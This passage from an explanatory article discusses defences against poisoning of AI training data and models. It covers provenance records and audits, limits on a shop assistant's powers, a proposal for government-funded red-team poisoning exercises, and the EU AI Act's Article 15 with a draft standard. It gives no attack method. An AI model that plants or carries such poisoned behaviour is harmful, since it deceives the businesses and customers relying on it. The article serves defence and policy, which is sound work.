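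A developer who controls the training data should probably start with records, because they can't be made later. A company that only downloads finished models can record little provenance beyond the supplier's name and the file's hash, so it should spend its money on audits. The bicycle shop controls its fine-tuning data but downloads its starting model, so it could record who wrote each answer and scan the model before fine-tuning.

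Either choice still requires limits on what the model can do. A shop assistant that can answer questions but can't issue refunds or send customers' data anywhere will do less damage if every check fails.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose exercises, funded by the US government, in which security companies try to poison leading developers' models on isolated test systems. These could measure how often defenders catch attacks they didn't design themselves. But the detailed results would be classified, and other companies would receive only anonymised lessons, so the public evidence might not improve much.

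### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in recruitment and credit scoring. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which deals with products already under EU safety law. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks providers should prevent, although its summary isn't legally binding.

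The duty covers detection as well as prevention. A draft European standard, iTeh's *prEN 18282*, describes measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and on ready-made components such as a starting model. These measures apply "where appropriate", and the law firm Lewis Silkin sees some proportionality in Article 15 because solutions have to suit the risks and circumstances. A recruitment company might therefore need more elaborate checks than a shop whose assistant answers questions about tyres. The shop's assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

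Article 15, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That clearly includes a stranger who plants a poisoned web page, but it's less clear how it applies to a contractor or employee who misuses their permission to edit the data.
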